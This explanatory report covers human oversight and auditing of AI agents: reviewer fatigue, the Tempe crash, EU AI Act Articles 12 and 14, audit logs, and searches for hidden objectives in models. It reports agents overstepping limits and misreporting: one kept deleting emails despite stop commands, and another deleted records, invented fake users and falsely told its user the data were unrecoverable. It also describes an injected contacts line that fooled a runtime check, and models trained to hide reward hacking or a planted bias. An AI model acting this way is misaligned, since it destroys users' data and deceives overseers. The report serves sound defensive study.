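The planted errors also have to be rare. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. If one test decision in 20 were wrong, the reviewers would be more alert than usual. Planting ten errors a day would raise the error rate only from one to two in 1,000, and the company would reach its 200 planted errors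 after 20 days.

The company should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not which errors are planted, and its software has to remove them before any money moves. It should also count how many sound decisions the reviewers reverse, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for other signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer who doesn't ask for more information when the stakes are higher. They admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers who expect that may try to improve their measurements instead of their decisions.

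### Why overseers miss errors

At 30 seconds a decision, a reviewer sees 960 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and about one of them is wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people do badly in jobs like this. Engineers automate the routine work and leave people the rare cases the machine can't handle. But people learn to handle difficult cases by doing routine ones, so the more the machine does, the less prepared they are to take over.

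Government policies often assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies. Some forbid decisions made solely by an algorithm, some require that a person be free to override it, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green concluded from the available experiments and field studies that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. They accept bad advice and override good advice, and neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this. Most of his evidence concerns people who receive a score or recommendation from an algorithm, which is easier to check than an agent's long series of actions. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. A planted-error test is one way to get such evidence.

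Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make the overseer's job harder because she has to follow plans, tool calls and messages that arrive faster than she can read them, while also trying to do her own work. After approving many harmless requests, people stop reading new ones, which researchers call approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard this fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them innocent-looking summaries.

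Giving agents more freedom doesn't necessarily mean overseeing them less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents act without approval more often than other users did, but interrupted them more often too. These users may have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stopping it if needed, which could be sensible for reversible actions. The measurements don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

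Overseers also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu in which experienced software developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions save time and are often true. A refund reviewer who reads only the agent's one-line reason for a refusal takes a similar shortcut.

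The best numbers on loss of skill come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

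The study wasn't randomized, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors worked alone, which isn't the same as how well they supervise a machine. The result is still worrying for oversight, because a supervisor must be able to see what the machine missed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite some evidence that is much further from the subject, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a chatbot.

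They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine leaves the decision to the user, while an agent acts on the assumption that she has authorised it, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. Their reply is plausible, but it comes from a position paper, and they didn't follow any overseers over time. The refund company could check whether its own reviewers adapt by repeating the planted-error test every few months.

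Poor oversight may also make the agent worse. If the company trains the agent on its reviewers' approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent will learn to write confident, simple summaries. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility but don't show that it has happened.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to ask people to make fewer decisions. The company can let software check anything that requires no judgement, such as whether an order number exists, and group related claims so that a reviewer sees them together. The reviewer can then focus on deletions and unusual payments.

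In some cases, Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberately making review less convenient. A reviewer might have to record her own decision before she sees the agent's, so that the agent's answer doesn't influence hers. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three similar designs on 199 people, including one that made them decide first and one that made them wait for the AI's advice. The designs reduced reliance on bad advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that chose review software based on reviewers' preferences might end up with a less effective design.

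Giving people back some of the work can also help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) ran a flight simulation in which an automated system monitored the engines and participants had to notice when it failed. Participants who took over the monitoring for ten minutes partway through detected significantly more failures afterwards than those who never took over. By analogy, the refund company could have each reviewer decide 20 claims a day without the agent, which would also help reviewers keep their skills.

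Both experiments were short, unlike a job that lasts years, and Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of their whole set of remedies on people overseeing agents. They also recommend regular breaks, rotation between tasks, and separating the overseer's job from that of anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. These measures are easy enough to try without strong evidence, and the company can check whether its detection rate improves.

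How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether both reviewers miss the same errors. If each independently misses a quarter of errors, both will miss only about 6%. But the second reviewer adds much less if both read the same misleading summary, or if each assumes that the other is being careful. The company should use planted errors to test the pair together as well as each reviewer alone.

### The Tempe crash

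On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. She had a clear view of the road, three weeks of training and working controls. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start avoiding the crash.

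Vasquez was looking down. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no activity, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, police had determined that she was watching *The Voice*. She had completed the same route in self-driving mode 73 times.

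The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted where she was going. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to then hold back hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. Uber had also programmed it not to brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer prevent. Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

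Uber had made itself very dependent on her attention. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

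Uber filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed those of Vasquez. Uber knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 of them breaking its rule against doing so in the year before the crash. The recording of Vasquez's last trip showed investigators what she had been doing, but only after Herzberg had died. If she had done the same on earlier trips, regular checks of the recordings might have revealed it in time for Uber to act.

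After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's braking system switched on, and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB judged that these changes began to address the problem.

### Who takes the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to this ranking. He thinks that after so many routine trips the driver was bound to become less vigilant, and that the term "automation complacency" wrongly places the fault inside the driver's head.

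The consequences followed an order similar to the NTSB's, although the NTSB doesn't decide legal liability. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

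The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the nearest human operator, who may have had little control, absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Ben Green sees the same danger in government, where an oversight policy can shift responsibility from the agency and its supplier to front-line staff.

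Vasquez is an imperfect example because she broke a rule she knew about and could probably have saved Herzberg by watching the road. But Uber could have predicted that some operator would eventually look away, and it had removed much of what would have protected a pedestrian when that happened.

The refund company's reviewers are closer to what Elish describes. If a reviewer misses the one bad decision among the 960 in her shift, her name is on the approval. Before blaming her, an investigator should ask what she could see, how long she had, and how many planted errors reviewers miss at that pace. If they miss a quarter of the planted errors, an occasional miss is a normal result of the workload, and the manager who chose that workload should answer for it.

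### Limits and stop commands that failed

Vasquez's car would have slowed if she had braked. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes two cases in which people were paying attention and the agent caused damage anyway.

A researcher at Meta gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but it kept going until she terminated the process by hand. In another case, an entrepreneur using a coding agent made by Replit wrote his most important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented 4,000 fake user records, and falsely told him that he couldn't recover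 the data.

Huang relies on other people's accounts, and two cases can't show how common such failures are, but they do show how an overseer's equipment can fail her. The researcher's stop command was a message to the agent, so it worked only if the agent read it and complied. The entrepreneur had to ask the agent how bad the damage was. At the refund company, an off switch that the agent can't interfere with would avoid the first problem, and letting managers inspect the customer database themselves would avoid the second. The company should test the switch from whatever device the overseer will have with her in an emergency.

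Huang argues more broadly that people approve single operations, while the harm often comes from the operations' combined effect. A record might contain 47 approvals without showing that effect. A refund reviewer could approve 40 payments to 40 accounts, each supported by a plausible claim, and never learn that all the accounts belong to the same person. Checking each claim more carefully wouldn't help her much. She needs a screen that connects the claims, or a limit on what the agent can pay to linked accounts.

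### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

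The two articles therefore cover most of what an overseer needs, but the Act sets hardly any numerical requirements. One exception is that, for most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise the Act sets no minimum detection rate, maximum workload or time limit for a stop to take effect. As Huang points out, it also doesn't specify whether someone should oversee individual operations or their combined outcome. Some vagueness is reasonable in a law that covers both recruitment software and medical devices, and Article 14 requires measures in proportion to the risk. But a company could appoint a trained, authorised overseer and give her a stop button without ever finding out whether she notices problems.

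The refund company could supply its own measurements.

| What the overseer should be able to do | What the company could measure |
|---|---|
| Spot anomalies | Share of planted errors that she catches, for each type of error |
| Avoid relying on the agent too much | How much her accuracy falls when she sees the agent's wrong answer first |
| Reverse a decision | Share of her reversals that turn out to be right |
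| Interrupt the agent | Minutes from the start of an unannounced drill until payments stop |

Most of the high-risk duties, including those in Article 14, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent probably belongs to neither group, so its overseers will be tested only if the company decides to test them.

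## Keeping records that show what the system did

An investigator can find out what was on a reviewer's screen when she approved a bad refund only if the software saved it at the time. The company therefore has to decide what to record before it knows what will go wrong.

### Five questions about one email

Nian and colleagues illustrate auditability with an agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have. To reach a verdict, an auditor has to establish what the agent did and in what context, whether it broke a stated rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

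Suppose the agent took seven steps. It read the customer records, queried the service, drafted an email and tried to send it, but a policy check blocked the attempt. The agent then rewrote the email, got an employee's approval and sent it. The company logs only successful tool calls, so its log contains only the customer records lookup, the service query and the final email. The entry for the customer records leaves out what the agent requested and received.

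| Auditor's question | Dimension | Measures | Result for this log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of necessary details kept for each | 60%; 83% |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases in the log; amount of the run that is missing | 33%; four steps |
| Did it follow the rules? | Policy checkability | Share of rules the log can settle; time from a violation to its discovery | 50%; no violation established |
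| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average links recovered | 0%; 1.2 |
| Is the evidence trustworthy? | Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the log | 0; nothing to verify |

Five actions by the agent and the employee matter here: the two queries, the blocked attempt, the approval and the final email. The log includes three of them, the two queries and the final email. If each entry needs four details, and the customer query has only two while the other entries have all four, the entries are 83% complete on average. The run had six phases (gathering information, drafting, the blocked attempt, rewriting, approval and sending), and the log covers only the first and last.

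The company has four rules for the agent: it may read only the relevant customer's records, contact only listed services, email only one person at a time, and email customer data only with approval. The log records which service the agent contacted and how many people it emailed, so a reviewer can check the second and third rules but not the other two. For each recorded action, the log identifies the tool and the agent but not the employee who set the task, so the chain of responsibility is always incomplete.

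Anyone reading this log would see an uneventful run. They couldn't tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake after the policy check caught it or had reworded the email until it passed.

Nian and colleagues propose that each deployer set a minimum for most of these measures, but give no guidance on how high it should be. Averages can also mislead, since a log with 99% of the refund agent's actions would be of little use if the missing 1% were the account deletions.

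### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The log has no approval field, so however much else the company logs, it can't tell whether the agent followed the rule about emailing customer data. An employee's name in that field would show that the agent complied, and "none requested" would show that it broke the rule.

Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let π be a rule, L the log, F(π) the set of fields needed to decide the rule, and S(π) the steps of the run that could supply them. Let R(s, L) be the fields about step s that someone can recover from the log. Provided S(π) isn't empty,

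if some f ∈ F(π) is missing from R(s, L) for every s ∈ S(π), then π(L) = ⊥,

where ⊥ means undecidable. In words, if a rule depends on a field that the log doesn't have for any relevant step, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule.

The proof is short because Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only when the log contains every field the rule needs. This definition is a little too strict, since a log showing that the email contained no customer data would establish compliance even if it didn't record approval. The proposition also covers only the log, and an auditor might find the approval in the employee's messages.

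An approval field in an agent's records will stay empty unless the agent's work includes a point at which someone can approve. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined three sets of recorded runs that researchers use to study attacks on agents, and found that approvals were rare. In AgentDojo, the largest set, none of the 6,899 runs contained an explicit approval, because the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. In τ-bench, whose instructions tell agents to ask before changing anything, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained the user's permission before a change.

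If a log contains no approvals, a rule that every bank transfer needs one will flag every transfer. In one set of AgentDojo tests, this caught 79% of successful attacks but also flagged 11 of 25 harmless runs. Checking the recipient's identity and flagging only transfers to unfamiliar accounts reduced the false alarms to six, but caught only 70% of the attacks. These figures come from test runs, and companies' own logs may be better or worse.

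### Choosing what to record

A log of an agent's tool calls doesn't always explain a failure. The Meta researcher's agent deleted her emails after its memory system dropped her instruction to wait. A log of its tool calls would show the deletions but not the lost instruction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) therefore proposes also adding an entry whenever information moves between the agent's working text, its memory and the outside world, including when software shortens a long conversation.

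In one study, researchers planted faults in 120 runs, such as dropped instructions and reused approvals, and tried to trace each one to the step where it began. They succeeded in 16.7% of runs with a log of tool calls and in 98.3% with their full record. But they chose the kinds of faults their record was designed to capture, so real failures may be harder to trace.

An investigator also needs to know how people had set up the system. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, what instructions and settings it had, who approved its release, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many companies this information is scattered across engineering tools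 and email threads. The refund company could avoid this problem by attaching a version number to every decision and keeping a dated record of what each version contained and who approved it.

Auditors will apply some rules that don't exist yet. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) considers an organisation that has an incident, writes a new rule and wants to know whether earlier runs broke it. The rule might forbid agents from emailing an address the user never mentioned. The organisation can check old runs only if it kept both the address and the user's request, even though no rule required it to keep either at the time. It is therefore sensible to record the basic facts of every consequential action, including refusals and blocked attempts.

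The record of an approval should include more than a yes or no. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries a task or restarts after a crash can use one approval several times. If an employee approves the deletion of one account, the record should identify the account and show how many times the agent has acted on the approval.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. These logs can give an investigator useful leads. But a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so Shah and Kathrotia have the software around the model write the entries.

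### Protecting the record

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

- **Level 0:** people can change entries without anyone being able to tell.
- **Level 1:** people can add entries but can't delete or reorder them.
- **Level 2:** a chain of hashes links the entries, so that a change to one is detectable.
- **Level 3:** digital signatures let an outsider check the entries without relying on the original system.

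A hash is a short value that software computes from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different hash. In a chained log, the hash of entry n depends on the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash (hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)). If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 1,000, its hash no longer matches, and they have to recompute that hash and the 500 after it to hide the change.

Someone with full control of the log could rewrite it in moments. A signature stops anyone who lacks the signing key, but a company that holds both the log and the key can rewrite the log and sign it again. Shah and Kathrotia don't try to protect against such an operator. The refund company could reassure outsiders by sending the latest hash to its insurer every evening. It could still rewrite the current day's entries, but any change to an earlier day would produce a hash that didn't match the insurer's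 copy. The company has to start early, because signing an old log can't prove that nobody altered it beforehand.

Signatures can also protect parties that did nothing wrong. *AUDITA* (2026) builds on PeerReview, an earlier system in which every computer signs its messages so that there is always evidence to refute a false accusation against one that works correctly. If the refund company and its payment processor disagreed about who had changed an account number, signed copies of their messages could show which of them did it.

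But a well-protected log can contain false information. The check for unfamiliar accounts in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested whether a recipient had appeared earlier in the log. When the researchers planted one line that looked like a contacts entry, the check accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. Nobody had tampered with the log, which accurately recorded a misleading message. The researchers defeated this attack by making the check trust only information returned by a lookup the agent had made.

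At a minimum, the agent must not be able to edit its own log. The manager who answers for the agent shouldn't be able to either, since she may have something to hide. When agents from several organisations work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping their records consistent. According to Nian and colleagues, combining the records into one verdict is still unsolved when each organisation holds only part of the evidence.

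### Storage, retention and privacy

Text records take little time to write and little space to store. In 20,000 trials, Shah and Kathrotia's software took a median of 12.5 to 81.6 millionths of a second to write an entry, depending on its type, and the entries averaged 524 bytes. If the refund agent produced 20 entries per request, it would generate 200,000 a day, or about 105 megabytes. A year's entries would take up about 38 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Storing the full text of messages and documents would take more space. Recording an agent that works by looking at a screen takes much more, because the screenshots for 1,000 entries can take up anywhere from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

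The company should keep records for at least as long as a harm might take to appear. Thirty days would be enough for wrong payments if the company checks for them every week, but not for a data leak that someone discovers after six months. If the agent saves something from a conversation in its long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the original conversation for as long as the memory lasts. Otherwise, nobody could find out later where a false memory came from.

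Privacy is a stronger reason than cost to record less. If the log holds a full copy of the email that disclosed customer data, the data could also leak from the log, and more employees may be able to read it. Detailed logs can also conflict with data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR, which require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need.

One compromise is to keep the full text in an encrypted store that few people can open, and put only its hash in the log. The company can then delete text it no longer needs without breaking the chain. After that, it could still prove when the agent sent an email, but not what the email said unless somebody else had a copy.

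Ordinary hashes don't hide short pieces of information well. Someone could identify the customer behind a hash by hashing every customer's email address and looking for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. An investigator with the key could check whether the agent had emailed a particular address, while someone who stole only the log would learn very little. Nian and colleagues list several protections of this kind but haven't established which leave a record good enough for an audit.

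### One checkpoint for recording and blocking

The most convenient time to record an action is just before the agent takes it, which is also the last chance to stop it. Aegis, the gate that stopped all 48 test attacks, does both (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026, *AEGIS*). It searches each tool call for 22 suspicious patterns, applies the company's rules, and adds its decision to a chained log as a signed entry. When a person approves a call, the log automatically includes the field that was missing in the email example.

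Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the program added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. Twenty calls per refund would add about a sixth of a second, whereas a language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. Yuan and colleagues ran the test on a local installation, so a checkpoint on a distant server would take longer. These delays also exclude the wait for a person's decision, which can last up to five minutes.

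The same checkpoint can therefore serve both prevention and accountability, so the company has to build only one. But both can fail together, because the checkpoint can neither block nor record a call that bypasses it. The refund company could reduce this risk by having its payment processor reject any instruction without the checkpoint's signature. It could also compare the log with the processor's records every day, since a payment with no matching log entry would reveal a bypass.

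### How auditable are current agents?

Nian and colleagues argue that today's agents are poorly prepared for audits. Their evidence comes from *Agent Audit* (2026), a program that searches an agent's code and configuration for security weaknesses without running the agent. In six well-known open-source projects, it reported 617 weaknesses and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. Nian and colleagues reason that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

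This evidence is indirect, because a security weakness isn't the same as a missing record. Some of the reported weaknesses may also be harmless in practice. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a rival tool, argues that this kind of search can't show that anyone could trigger a weakness in a real run, and reports that *Agent Audit* found no confirmed vulnerabilities in Langflow, a program for building agents. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw with a later version of their tool, it classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design. That proportion may not apply to the six projects, but the tool placed only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence category.

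*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit a group of agents when the logs are gone. Each agent gets a secret key that slightly biases its choice of words, so an auditor who has the keys can later work out which agent wrote which part of a document. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly.

Identifying which agent caused a failure is harder. When the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks, standard methods identified the responsible agent at most 4% of the time. The hidden signals raised this to 22–24%, compared with 33–54% when the names were intact. The method works only if every agent carries the signal from the start, so it is another form of advance record-keeping. It also would not help with a payment or deletion that left no text behind.

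Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the same group of researchers built all three tools. Nobody in the group has yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed agent. The work shows that good records are technically feasible. To measure directly how auditable agents are, someone would need to run a range of them and score their logs on the five dimensions.

### Article 12 of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 12* page says that high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the requirement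 takes effect on the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the human oversight duty in Article 14.

Article 12 doesn't list the fields a log must contain for most systems, but it does for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. In the 2024 text, which DATUREX reproduces, their logs must at least include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The record of who verified the result is much like the approval field in the email example. Without it, an auditor couldn't check whether two people had confirmed a match, as the Act requires.

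Article 12 also doesn't require hash chains or signatures, or set how long anyone must keep the logs. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. *AUDITA* mentions a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft covers chained and optionally signed records of agents' actions, and includes an explicit mapping to Article 12. The refund company could adopt such a standard voluntarily.

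### Accountability without an audit trail

Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They call a system accountable if an auditor can determine from the log alone whether it followed the rules and who was responsible for any violation. The claim is almost certainly true under that definition, but accountability also includes making someone pay for harm, which can require much less evidence.

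Suppose the law made companies strictly liable for disclosing customer data. The customer would have to show that the email came from the company, disclosed her data and harmed her. The recipient's copy might prove most of this, and it wouldn't matter whether an employee had approved the email. A company could achieve a similar result by promising in its contracts to pay for any harm its agent does.

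The company would still need a record to work out whether to change the agent, the policy check or the employee's instructions. It might also need one to recover the money from a supplier whose software was at fault, and a regulator would need one to penalise somebody for ignoring the approval rule. Strict liability may even encourage better records. Under a negligence rule, customers could use a detailed log to prove that the company was careless, but a company that has to pay regardless has less to fear from one. It would still be somewhat tempted to keep poor records, because a log might help customers trace a leak to the company.

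Investigators can also use evidence from outside the system. After the Tempe crash, they relied partly on the driver's phone to learn what she had been doing, and Hugging Face could reconstruct an attack by agents that another company was running. The case for keeping records is strongest when a verdict depends on something that leaves no trace elsewhere, such as an employee's click on an approval button.

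Even a complete log shows only the order of events, and an investigator still has to work out what caused what. Suppose a company's AI agent read a message telling it to attach a customer's file, and then did so. It might have attached the file anyway. To check, the company could repeat the task 20 times with the message and 20 times without it. If the agent attached the file in 18 of the runs with the message and only one of the runs without it, the message was probably the cause. The company can run this test only if it kept the original inputs and settings and can still use the same version of the model.

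Automated analysis is not yet reliable. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, the best method tested identified the decisive mistake in only 25.5% of failed tasks when given clean transcripts with the agents' names.

Finding the cause doesn't settle who should answer for it. If the message caused the disclosure, the company could blame the message's sender, the employee who gave the agent access to the file, or the developer whose model followed the message. The choice depends on each one's duties, which the log can't show. Shah and Kathrotia cite a mathematical analysis of teams of people and agents. It found that when the members are autonomous enough and keep influencing one another, every method of dividing responsibility fails at least one of four basic requirements. Better audits don't solve this unless people also limit the team's autonomy.

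## Auditing the model and its conduct

An auditor can't learn everything about an AI system from its records, even good ones. Suppose she reads the refund agent's log and finds that the agent followed every rule last month. She still doesn't know how it would treat a kind of claim that nobody made that month, or whether managers got the required approvals before they changed its instructions.

To answer those questions, she would have to examine both what the model tends to do, including in situations that haven't arisen yet, and the procedures of the organisations that build and run it. These two kinds of audit require different access.

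| What she examines | Access she needs | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| The model's dispositions | Freedom to question the model at length, and preferably its internal workings and training data | She found no harmful tendency with the tools and time she had |
| The agent's conduct | Logs, payment records, complaints and the rules in force at the time | The agent followed the rules in the cases she checked, so its error rate is probably below some figure |
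| The organisation's procedures | Documents, internal messages and private interviews with staff | People did what the organisation had promised |

The refund company can open its own records to an auditor, but it can't show her the training data of a model it bought from someone else. Whether it passes an audit of its procedures also depends on how demanding they are, so it would pass if it had promised to review only one decision a week and did so.

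### What a clean test can establish

If the refund agent passes 3,000 random tests without an error, the company can say with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. An agent with that error rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). More generally, if an agent passes n random tests without an error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n.

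An error rate just under 1 in 1,000 still allows almost ten errors a day. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the company would need about three million clean tests, as many requests as the agent handles in 300 days. A single error in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 1 in 630, and the company would need about 4,750 tests in total, with only that one error, to get back to 1 in 1,000.

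Whether a limit is low enough depends on what the agent is doing. If it proposes 40 account deletions a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, it will propose a wrong one every 25 days on average.

The calculation also assumes that future requests resemble the tests. Suppose a certain phrase makes the agent approve any claim, and one customer in 10,000 happens to use it. A test of 3,000 random requests has a 74% chance of missing the phrase. Once customers tell each other about it, thousands might use it in a day. The company therefore also needs testers who look for ways to make the agent fail, although their results can't be used to estimate the error rate for ordinary requests.

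### What a sample of decisions can reveal

Reviewing 2% of the agent's decisions means reading 200 a day, which takes an hour and 40 minutes at 30 seconds each. If the agent makes ten errors a day, the chance that a day's sample contains at least one is only 18% (1 − 0.98^10). Over 30 days, with 300 errors, the chance rises to 99.8%. If reviewers recognise only three-quarters of the errors they see, their chance of catching at least one is 14% in a day and 98.9% over 30 days.

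Over 30 days, the sample would contain about six errors. That may be enough to show a pattern, such as four refusals that ignored a customer's photographs, but it gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Six errors in 6,000 decisions are consistent with a true rate of about 0.4 to 2.2 per 1,000, so the rate could double without the company being able to tell.

A single wrong account deletion has only a 2% chance of being in the sample, and even if a reviewer finds it, the account is already gone. Auditors can sample refunds, which can be reversed, but they should review every irreversible action.

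### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Most tests of a model reveal only the behaviour they happen to provoke. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could uncover an objective that a model had learned to conceal. They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the designers didn't intend, and then trained it to hide this objective. Four human teams searched the model without knowing what was there, and three found the objective.

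Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A team also can't repeat the search once it knows the answer. For these reasons, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent for the search, which could start afresh each time.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version always praised AI researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers also trained every version not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

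The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each version, used whatever extra tool the researchers gave it, and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. It repeated this 16 times for each version and set of tools.

| Tool the investigator had in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI that wrote many pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
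| A second AI that set up conversations in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI that wrote the openings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools get the model to produce text in an unusual way. A model that has learned not to reveal something when it answers a question may still reveal it when it writes the question. When Sheshadri and colleagues made the model write as a user, the version that praised Anthropic's researchers produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

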